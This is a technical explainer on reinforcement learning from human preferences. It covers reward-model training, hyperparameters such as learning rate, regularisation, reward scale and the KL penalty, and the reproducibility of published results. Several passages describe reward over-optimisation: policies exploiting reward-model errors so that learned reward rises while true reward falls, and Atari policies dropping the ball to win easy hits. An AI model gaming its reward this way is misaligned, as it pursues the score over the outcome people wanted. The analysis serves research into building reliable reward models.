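# Hyperparameter sensitivity and reproducibility in reinforcement learning from human preferences

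## How does learning from human preferences work, and what settings does it have?

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. People compare pairs of behaviours and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from these choices to predict how much people like a behaviour. A second network, the policy, chooses actions and learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. The method became famous with ChatGPT and is now best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

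In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward, such as the score in a game or the distance a simulated robot has walked. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm increases the probability of actions that led to more reward. This works well for games like Pong but badly for chores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Any simple formula for scrambling eggs well will probably reward some behaviour that nobody wanted. The paper's method instead learns the formula from people's judgements.

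Both networks have hyperparameters, which are settings that someone chooses before or outside training. Training itself adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the network. The best-known hyperparameter is the learning rate, which sets how far a network's parameters move at each update. The policy and the reward model each have one, and there are many other settings. Lambert (2025) warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, that published results in the field are "often noisy and hard to reproduce". He describes the method as now one part of the work done on a language model after its initial training, alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

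### The training loop

Training starts with a policy whose parameters are random, so the game character or robot moves aimlessly. Software cuts the recorded behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two of them. The person answers that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two are equal, or they can't tell. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a sentence or two about each task and told them to "select the one in which better things happen". The software records a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards the "can't tell" answers.

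Next, the reward model learns from the stored comparisons, and the policy trains on the reward model's predictions rather than a real score. As the policy's behaviour improves, the person compares new clips of it, and the reward model learns from those comparisons too. In the 2017 system, these processes ran at the same time and passed data to each other. For the Atari games, people or their stand-ins first judged 500 pairs of clips from the untrained policy, and the reward model made 200 passes over the data before the policy began to learn. The rate of new comparisons then fell during training.

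Choosing which clips to show is a design decision. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Regardless of how the pairs are chosen, every clip shows something the policy has done. Coverage is the extent to which the comparisons include the behaviours that a good policy would produce.

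### From choices to a reward

The reward model gives a number to every moment of a clip. Write R(A) for the total over clip A and R(B) for the total over clip B. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the two totals into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Chess ratings rest on the same idea: a gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the person chose. For one comparison it is

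loss = −μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) − μ(B) log P(B preferred to A)

where μ(A) is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and one half for a tie. The full loss adds this up over all comparisons.

Suppose the totals are 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. The formula gives A a probability of e²/(e² + e), about 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the gap between the totals is nearly three times as large and shifts the gap in B's favour. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies, and Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a chosen standard deviation before using it to train the policy.

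The model also includes a 10% chance that any given answer is random, because people misclick even when one clip is plainly better. The predicted probability of either choice therefore never drops below 5%, and a single careless answer can add at most about 3 to the loss.

### Training the policy

Once the reward model is in place, the rest is nearly ordinary reinforcement learning, and Christiano and colleagues took almost all of their policy settings unchanged from it. The entropy bonus, one of the policy settings, is extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the available actions, where p is the probability of each. A policy that picks between two actions at even odds has an entropy of 0.69, and one that picks the same one of two actions 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.06. The bonus is the entropy times a small weight, typically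 0.01, and it discourages the policy from settling early on one behavior.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on seven Atari games and on eight simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each task has a true reward, which they used to judge the result but hid from the policy. They blacked out the score display in the games. They also removed the signals that an episode had ended, since a robot can learn a lot about its task just from being reset whenever it falls over.

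The experiments used both real people and a synthetic labeller, a program that answers each comparison using the known true reward. The program is fast and makes no accidental errors, so it makes large numbers of experiments practical, but it leaves out the difficulties of human judgement.

On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where people did better because they had been told to prefer an upright robot.

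The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, the policy matched or came near ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Breakout and Space Invaders it improved a lot but did not match it. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy failed to clear the first level of Q*bert but beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

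The main result was the saving in human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. In the Atari runs, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 of the policy's 50 million steps, or about 0.55%. The method also taught behaviours that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour.

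How reliable each curve is depends partly on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's starting parameters and the actions it tries. Runs that differ only in their seed show how much of a result is chance. The synthetic curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games, but each human curve is a single run. So the broad claim that people can train these policies with a few hours of work looks solid, but a modest gap between human and synthetic answers on one game could be luck.

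### The language-model version

With language models, the policy writes text, and answers replace clips. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual three-step recipe.

People first write good answers, and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. This supervised model is the starting point for the policy. People then compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices. It gives each whole answer y to a prompt x one score, r(x, y), which replaces a clip's total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, people ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

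In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) updates the policy while limiting how much any one update can change it. The reward model stays as it is during this step, unlike in the 2017 loop. The policy does not simply maximise the score. It maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is a fixed reference model (usually the supervised model), and E is the average over prompts and over the answers the policy writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Written out, it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same prompts and answers. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain answer, the logarithm is 3.0, and at β = 0.05 that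 answer loses 0.15 from its reward. This cost is the KL penalty, and β is its weight.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives one reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Far from that text, the scores are unreliable, and training the policy to raise them can produce answers that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Measuring it requires a true reward, but written answers have no built-in score as games do. Some experimenters therefore use a larger "gold" reward model as the true reward and also use it to label the comparisons.

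### The settings at each stage

The 2017 paper gives a learning rate for its Atari policy but none for its reward model. The figure of 0.0003 comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which reused the same reward-model design but trained the policy with a different algorithm. Values of β also differ between papers. InstructGPT used 0.02, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for runs with its largest reward models.

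Regularisation is any measure that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Two common forms are dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and an L2 penalty, which pushes parameters towards zero.

| Stage | Setting | What it controls | Typical value | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (games) | Clip length | How much behaviour a person judges at once | 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds | Christiano and colleagues |
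| Comparisons (games) | Initial comparisons | How much the reward model learns from random behaviour | 500 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Reward model (games) | Learning rate | Size of each parameter update | 0.0003 | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Reward model (games) | Update schedule | How much fitting follows each stretch of new behaviour | 6,250 batches of 16 pairs per 100,000 steps | Ibarz and colleagues |
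| Reward model (games) | Regularisation | How closely the model fits its comparisons | Dropout of 0.5, plus an L2 penalty that adapts during training | Christiano and colleagues |
| Reward model (games) | Reward scale | Standard deviation of the reward the policy receives | 0.05 (1 on robot tasks) | Christiano and colleagues |
| Policy (games) | Learning rate | Size of each parameter update | 0.0007, falling steadily | Christiano and colleagues |
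| Policy (games) | Entropy bonus | Incentive to keep actions random | 0.01 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Policy (games) | Discount rate | How much later rewards count | 0.99 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Supervised model (language) | Learning rate | Size of each parameter update | 0.000003 | Huang and colleagues |
| Reward model (language) | Learning rate | Size of each parameter update | 0.000009 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
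| Reward model (language) | Epochs | Passes through the comparisons | 1 | Huang and colleagues |
| Policy (language) | Learning rate | Size of each parameter update | 0.000003 | Huang and colleagues |
| Policy (language) | β | Cost of moving away from the reference model | 0.05 | *Unpacking DPO and PPO* |
| Policy (language) | Clip range | How far PPO lets one round of updates shift the odds of a word | 0.2 | Huang and colleagues |
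| Policy (language) | Sampling temperature | Randomness of the answers written in training | 0.7 | Huang and colleagues |
| Policy (language) | Batch size | Answers per round of updates | 512 | Huang and colleagues |

### What it means to reproduce a result

Researchers use "reproduce" to mean several different things. One is rerunning the original code, perhaps with a new seed. A rerun can show that the code produces the published numbers, but it also repeats any mistakes in the code.

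A reimplementation is new code that follows the published method, so it also tests whether the written description is complete and correct, and often it isn't. Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 system for summarising Reddit posts and found that the paper had left out a square root that the code used in setting the reward model's starting parameters. Someone working from the paper alone would unknowingly have started training from different parameters.

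Replicating a finding requires matching its conclusion more closely than its details. Huang and colleagues used different language models and a different learning rate from OpenAI's, and they also found that larger models learn to write better summaries. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari policies again learned from comparisons alone on most of the games shared with the 2017 paper, though the scores on several of those games were far from the original ones. Whether that counts as a successful reproduction depends on whether the goal was to match the scores or the conclusion. When a reimplementation falls short, one cannot tell from the final score alone whether the cause is a setting missing from the paper, a bug in the new code, an unlucky seed or a finding that was never right.

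## How do the reward model's learning rate and regularisation change what it learns?

A reward model usually has many more parameters than comparisons to learn from. Christiano and colleagues' Atari network is tiny by today's standards, but the layer sizes in their appendix imply at least 64,000 parameters, and a run with human answers gave it 5,500 comparisons. Each comparison also carries little information, and Ibarz and colleagues reckon that a person supplies "only a few hundred bits per hour". A network with this many parameters can match nearly all the answers by learning coincidences, such as a patch of background that happened to appear in more of the winning clips. Such a model has overfitted, meaning that it predicts the comparisons it trained on well and new ones badly.

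The loss function makes the problem worse. Suppose the model already ranks every training pair correctly, with a gap of 2 between the totals. The loss on each pair is 0.13. Doubling every output widens the gap to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.02, although the model has learned nothing new about people's preferences. Widening the gaps further always lowers the loss, so training has no natural stopping point. On a new pair that the model ranks the wrong way round, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.1 to 4.0. Loss on new comparisons can therefore rise while accuracy stays the same. Rescaling the output before the policy trains on it removes the increase in scale, but not any accidental patterns the model has memorised.

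### Learning rate, epochs and batch size

An epoch is one pass through the data, so

number of updates = epochs × comparisons / batch size

Most of these systems use the Adam optimiser, which moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each update. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is therefore a rough limit on how far a parameter can move from its starting value during training. More epochs, a higher learning rate or smaller batches all raise this limit.

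Language-model and Atari systems differ greatly in how often they reuse a comparison. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses one epoch and batches of 600, so a pilot run on 75,000 comparisons makes 125 updates and uses each comparison once. Ibarz and colleagues trained their reward model on 50,000 batches of 16 pairs before the main loop began. These pairs all came from the first 500 comparisons, so each comparison was used about 1,600 times. The main loop added 50 million draws from a pool that never exceeded 6,800 comparisons, or over 7,000 draws per comparison on average. With that much repetition, a network can easily memorise its data.

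Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested six settings on language-model reward models. ResponseRank is a training method that uses how strongly people prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer, and the sweep covered both this method and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The models had 8 billion parameters and fewer than 8,000 training comparisons. The six settings were:

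- the learning rate
- the number of epochs
- gradient accumulation, which sets the effective batch size
- gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient in any one update
- warmup, the share of training during which the learning rate climbs to its full value
- weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero

Settings that control the amount of optimisation, especially the number of epochs and the learning rate, had the most effect. Several others made almost no difference, and both methods worked reasonably well across a range of values.

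Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models for different numbers of epochs and scored them on two test sets. The first was held-out comparisons from MultiPref, the dataset they trained on. The second was *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built mostly from new prompts by real users. In most of its six areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The scores below are for the ordinary loss, averaged over 30 seeds.

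| Training | MultiPref, 10% of the data | MultiPref, all the data | RewardBench 2, 10% of the data | RewardBench 2, all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 71.8% | 74.2% | 29.9% | 51.1% |
| 3 epochs | 71.0% | 70.9% | 33.2% | 52.6% |

The third epoch lowered the MultiPref score by 3.3 points, far more than the margin of error of about half a point. With three epochs, training on ten times as many comparisons did not improve the score. One likely reason is that the model memorised individual annotators' quirks. The training set used one annotator's answer for each pair, picked at random from four, while the test set used the majority's answer.

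The third epoch seems to have helped on RewardBench 2, though the 1.5-point gain is within the margin of error and came mostly from questions that test whether an answer is on topic. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the extra training teaches the model to spot off-topic answers while it overfits in other ways. They tuned their settings by hand using RewardBench 2, and their default is three epochs, whereas someone tuning on MultiPref would have stopped at two.

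Malik and colleagues also found that training for more than one epoch can help, contrary to the usual advice for language-model reward models. They too scored their models on RewardBench 2, so this result may partly reflect the benchmark.

With plenty of data, the learning rate matters less. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that training worked at any learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.00004, a twentyfold range. *WorldPM* (2025) found much the same with a 7-billion-parameter model, where 0.000003 was best by a small margin. It also found that larger batches, up to 40,000 comparisons each, did better for the same number of updates. But the runs with larger batches also used more data, so this doesn't show that batch size itself caused the improvement.

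*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows the limits of the rough ceiling. Its developers used batches of 256 during development and 10,240 for the final runs, so the final runs had one-fortieth as many updates per epoch. The learning rate at most tripled. The paper describes the effect on performance as negligible, although the ceiling implies that the final models should have learned much less. Updates from small batches are noisy and partly cancel out, so the parameters end up well short of the ceiling. The choice of data mattered more. When the developers trained a model in the same way on each existing public dataset, and on all of them combined, none of these models matched the one trained on their own curated mixture.

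These learning rates don't carry over to other kinds of model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained for 30,000 epochs at a learning rate of 2 to learn a reward function for a simple delivery task from between 434 and 1,793 preferences. That rate is 200,000 times the 0.00001 that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* settled on, but the reward function is also far smaller than a language model.

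### The regularisers in the Atari systems

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the reward model's L2 penalty automatically, using its loss on held-out comparisons (1/e of the data, or about 37%). The penalty grows when this loss exceeds 1.5 times the training loss, a sign of overfitting, and shrinks when it falls below 1.1 times the training loss. This allows some overfitting, because a model that does equally well on training and held-out comparisons may not have learned all it could from the training set.

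A fixed regularisation penalty would have to suit both the 500 comparisons at the start of a run and the thousands at the end. Ibarz and colleagues instead started the penalty's weight at 0.0001 and let it change by 0.1% per update. At that rate, the weight can double in about 700 updates and could grow 500-fold in one round of 6,250.

Both systems also used dropout. Christiano and colleagues give the value as "α = 0.5" and Ibarz and colleagues as "α = 0.8". Neither group explains whether α is the fraction of the network that dropout switches off or the fraction it leaves on. This makes no difference at 0.5, but at 0.8 someone rebuilding the system could drop either 80% or 20% of the channels.

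Ibarz and colleagues also added random noise to the input images, with an amplitude of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so that the network could not rely on the exact value of a few pixels. In addition, they added the square of the predicted rewards to the loss. This penalises large outputs, which directly counters the tendency of the gaps to keep growing.

The 2017 system averaged the rewards from three reward models, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The models should therefore overfit in different ways, and some of their errors should cancel. An ensemble also makes fuller use of the labels, because a comparison held back from one model can still train another. Ibarz and colleagues returned to a single model because they found that choosing clips by the ensemble's disagreement was no better than choosing at random, and that the ensemble slowed down the reward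 model's updates. These findings don't show whether averaging the rewards helps.

### What the 2017 ablations tested

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributed. Christiano and colleagues ran their ablations with synthetic labels. They used 700 comparisons and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 comparisons and three runs for each game.

Christiano and colleagues' "no regularization" run removed the L2 penalty but kept dropout, so it measures the effect of adding the penalty to dropout. Their run without an ensemble also chose clips at random, because a single model can't provide the disagreement between models otherwise used to select them. Isolating the effect of averaging therefore requires a comparison with another run that kept the ensemble but chose clips at random. Christiano and colleagues write that regularisation and the ensemble had both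 helped in early experiments. However, they give no figures for either ablation and do not discuss the results in the text, so readers have to estimate the size of each effect from learning curves that average three or five runs.

Clip length greatly affected performance on the robot tasks. When Christiano and colleagues used single steps instead of the usual clips of 15 to 60 steps, matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. With longer clips, the model learned more per comparison but less per frame, presumably because one answer about a long clip doesn't show which moment determined it. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team aimed for the shortest clip in that range.

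They also tried replacing comparisons with the true total score of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to predict. On the games, neither was consistently better.

### Allowing for careless answers

Half of the 10% of answers that both Atari systems treat as random will be right by luck, so this amounts to assuming that 5% are wrong. If P is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to a choice, training uses

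P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

in its place. The main effect is on answers that contradict the model. Suppose the model scores clip A above clip B by a gap d, but the person picked B. The formula gives A a probability of P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and the loss is −log(1 − P). The gradient of this loss with respect to d, which measures how hard the answer pulls the gap back towards B, is simply P. With the correction it becomes

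0.9P(1 − P) / (0.9(1 − P) + 0.05)

| Gap in favour of the clip the person rejected | Pull without the correction | Pull with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

Without the correction, the answers that look most like mistakes influence the reward model most. The correction makes an answer's influence peak at a gap of about 1.5 and then fall, so that at a gap of 5 a mistaken answer has about a ninth of the influence it would otherwise have.

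If the reward model is confidently wrong, the correction for labelling mistakes weakens the effect of a correct label just as it would a mistaken one. The correction also removes a useful limit on the gap between the two responses' rewards. Suppose people prefer A to B 95% of the time and choose B by mistake the other 5%. Without the correction, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9, where the predicted probability of choosing A matches the observed 95%. With it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the other regularisers have to limit the gap.

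Ibarz and colleagues put the mistake rate in their human experiments at 5 to 10%, so the 5% assumption was, if anything, low. To test how mistakes affect performance, they made the synthetic labeller answer wrongly at different rates. Rates of 5 to 10% did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in that game are rare, so most pairs of clips are ties and the model has few informative answers to learn from, which probably means each wrong answer does more harm. With noisy labels, the learned reward also sometimes rose while the game score fell.

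These tests cover only random mistakes, but annotators also make consistent ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, though the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The policy then sometimes did better by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. A correction for random answers can't help with these errors, because the model is learning what the annotator taught it.

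### Does accuracy on new comparisons predict a good policy?

Researchers usually choose a reward model's settings by its accuracy or loss on held-out comparisons. Measuring these takes little compute, but they only weakly predict how well the reward model will do its job of training a good policy.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained policies on different reward models in a synthetic setting. It found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The method of measuring accuracy also significantly affected how well it predicted policy quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier papers that also found that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily give a better language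 model.

Part of the reason is that accuracy only measures how often the better answer got the higher score. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviours that the reward model overrates. Wen and colleagues explain their results partly by this effect, which they call regressional Goodhart. Two reward models could each be right 90% of the time, but if one makes its mistakes on answers of nearly equal quality and the other gives an enormous score to one bad behaviour, only the second will ruin the policy.

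A poor fit can also be harmless. Ibarz and colleagues' reward model for Enduro had a training loss more than four times the lowest possible, which looked like the worst fit of their nine games. The labeller expressed a preference even when two clips differed by a single point, and the model never learned those distinctions. But it did learn that crashes are bad, and the policy trained on it beat the human expert.

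The best evidence in favour of accuracy comes from Malik and colleagues. Across a large set of reward models, they found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The benchmark tests something close to this. They also call the scores a helpful signal for PPO training, but performance could drop significantly if the reward model was built from a different line of models than the policy, even when the reward model had scored well.

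Kaufmann and colleagues measured reward-model accuracy and policy quality on simulated control tasks. On a motorway-merging task, reward models trained with their method and with the ordinary loss differed in accuracy by at most one percentage point, but their method gave the better policy at all four levels of label noise. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, adding noise cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 99.5% to 85.7%, while the policy's final reward fell only from 5,084 to 4,492. The held-out labels were probably noisy too, which would make the model look less accurate than it was. With five runs per setting, the margins of error on those rewards are also above 700, so the HalfCheetah result is only suggestive.

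Accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models but a poor way to choose between good ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used pilot runs to choose a learning rate of 0.00001 over 0.000002, based on the loss on 512 held-out comparisons. That loss shows which rate produces a reward model that better predicts people's choices, but finding out which reward model produces the better policy would require training a policy with each.

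## Why does the scale of the learned reward matter?

A reward model's outputs have no natural unit. Two models can rank every pair of clips the same way even though one gives rewards of around 0.1 and the other of around 10. This difference matters because most systems combine the reward with other terms, such as an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, and larger rewards make those terms count for less. If the policy trained on the reward alone, the scale would hardly matter.

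### What comparisons leave open

If the reward model adds a constant c to the reward for every step, two clips of 25 steps both gain 25c. The factor exp(25c) then cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine c. With language models, both answers in a comparison reply to the same prompt, so the reward model could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing any prediction.

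Multiplying every reward by the same positive number keeps the ranking of clips but scales the gaps between their rewards, which changes the predicted confidence. The predicted probability that people will choose the better clip is 62% for a gap of 0.5, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. Comparisons therefore constrain the scale, but only through how often people disagree. A synthetic labeller never contradicts itself, so the final scale depends on how long and how hard the reward model trains. Ibarz and colleagues call the scale "arbitrary".

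The offset c does not change the best policy in a task that never ends, because every policy earns it equally. If an episode can end early, a positive c rewards staying alive and a negative c rewards finishing quickly. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this by running each game as one continuous episode.

An offset also matters when other code assigns fixed rewards. In an earlier project that rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 language-model code, Huang and colleagues describe a rule that gives −1 to any answer without a full stop in the right place. If ordinary answers averaged −5 instead of 0, this rule would favor the answers it is meant to penalize.

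### How the scale changes the policy

Multiplying the reward by a in the language-model objective gives

E[a·r] − β·KL = a · (E[r] − (β/a)·KL)

The factor a in front of the objective doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by a is equivalent to dividing β by a. The same algebra applies to the weight of an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that an entropy bonus and a KL penalty differ only by a term that depends on the reference model, and this term is constant if the reference model picks every action equally often.

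The learned reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the Atari systems and 1 in the robot tasks. A fixed entropy bonus is therefore 20 times as large relative to the reward in the Atari systems, where a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 0.2 in the robot tasks.

To see how much this can matter, take the policy that maximises the objective exactly. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives its form:

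π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them 1 point higher. At β = 1, the best policy is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to write the higher-scoring answer as the other. At β = 0.1, it is e¹⁰ times (about 22,000 times) as likely. Leaving β at 1 and multiplying the reward by 10 would have the same effect.

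At β = 1, the best policy favors the better answer by the same odds that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for people. Smaller values of β exaggerate people's preferences. With a reward gap of 0.2, the formula predicts that people will choose the better answer about 55% of the time, but at β = 0.05 the best policy favors it by about 55 to 1. A small error in the reward model can then largely determine which answer the policy favors. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, so real policies are less extreme.

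In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen et al. (2026) argue that the KL-regularized objective itself reduces the variety of outputs, whichever algorithm optimises it. To fix this, they rescale the rewards so that the best policy gives substantial probability to all the high-reward regions.

A published β means little unless the paper also reports the spread of its rewards. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 and the 0.05 in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* would be equally strong penalties if the spread of InstructGPT's rewards were 40% as large as the other paper's.

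### What the Adam optimiser hides

Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It moves the parameter by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the whole objective by 20 multiplies both m and √v by 20, so the step stays almost the same. This can give the impression that reward scale doesn't matter.

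Adam rescales the sum of the gradients from the objective's terms, not each gradient separately. Suppose the reward contributes +1 to one parameter's gradient and the entropy bonus contributes −0.2, for a total of 0.8. Dividing the reward by 20 changes the total to 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15. If these gradients persist, Adam rescales both totals to the same step size, so the parameter moves just as fast in the opposite direction.

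The constant ε also limits how well Adam can compensate for the scale of the reward. When a parameter's typical gradient is the same size as ε, its updates are half as large as they would be without ε. Ibarz and colleagues used an ε of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the policy, compared with 10⁻⁸ for the reward model, so very small rewards could have slowed the policy's learning.

### How the Atari systems set the scale

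Over a full run of 50 million steps, Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output every 100,000 steps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, measured over all the clips in their stored comparisons. They chose 0.05 by experiment, saying that "deep RL is very sensitive to the reward scale" and that the value was important for stable training. They don't give results for other values, so the size of the effect is unknown.

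Their policy had no entropy bonus and instead explored by making random moves, with a probability that fell from 10% to 1% whatever the size of the rewards. But the scale of the rewards could still matter, because other parts of the training had a fixed size. In most runs the policy also learned from recordings of an expert player, and one term in its loss pushed the estimated value of the expert's move to at least 1 above the alternatives. Shrinking the rewards makes that margin relatively larger, which should keep the policy closer to the expert. The L2 penalty on the policy's parameters also stays the same when the rewards shrink.

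The team tried to remove the sensitivity with distributional reinforcement learning, in which the policy's network predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of their average. They expected a version based on quantiles to work better across different scales and improve performance. They could not stabilise training with either that version or the original, so they kept the fixed scale.

Christiano and colleagues normalised each of their three reward models separately before averaging them. Otherwise, a model with outputs ten times as large as the others' would have almost entirely determined the average. The step is easy to get wrong, and a normalisation bug was one of the problems Matthew Rahtz ran into when he rebuilt the 2017 system.

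### How language-model systems normalise rewards

OpenAI's 2019 code sets the reward scale by sampling answers from the reference model, scoring them, and choosing a multiplier and an offset that give the scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, if the raw scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the multiplier is 0.5 and the offset is −1.5. One unit of reward then always equals one standard deviation of the scores for the reference model's answers.

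The same code also adjusts β during training, raising it when the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is above a target and lowering it when the divergence is below the target. This partly corrects a badly chosen reward scale, because the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward is not fixed.

Other methods rescale during policy training. Whitening subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and Lambert says it helps stability more than squeezing rewards into the range from 0 to 1. Some systems whiten the rewards and others the advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. OpenAI's code whitens both, but adds the mean reward back afterwards.

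Whether whitening removes the effect of reward scale depends on whether the KL penalty is applied before or after it. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code normalises the score and then subtracts the penalty, so the penalty coefficient β is always set relative to a reward of standard size. OpenAI's code adds the penalty before whitening. Whitening then divides both by the same number, so their ratio still depends on the reward's original scale. *REINFORCE++* (2025) also includes the penalty in the reward, then whitens the advantages over a whole batch, typically of 1,024 answers or more.

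GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to each prompt, whitens their rewards within that group, and keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss. Whitening subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes any constant that the reward model adds for that prompt, which is sensible because comparisons don't determine that constant. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

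| Method | Source of the mean and standard deviation | Effect of doubling the reward model's raw outputs, with β fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise on reference answers | Reference model's answers | None |
| Normalise scores, then subtract the KL penalty | A set of scored answers | None |
| Subtract the KL penalty, then whiten | Current batch or minibatch | Same as halving β |
| GRPO with a separate KL penalty | Answers to one prompt | None |
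| Subtract the group mean only, with a separate KL penalty | Answers to one prompt (mean only) | Same as halving β |

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Methods that recompute the standard deviation of the scores during training can change the strength of the KL penalty even when β is fixed. If the policy's answers become more alike and the standard deviation of their scores falls from 1 to 0.25, normalising makes each difference between scores four times as large, which is equivalent to dividing β by 4. GRPO normalises the scores separately for each prompt, so the penalty is relatively weak on prompts where all the answers score about the same.

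*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO converts both to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With a learned reward, the small differences in the second group may be just reward-model error, yet they influence the policy as much as the large differences in the first. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, GRPO keeps only the sign of the reward difference.

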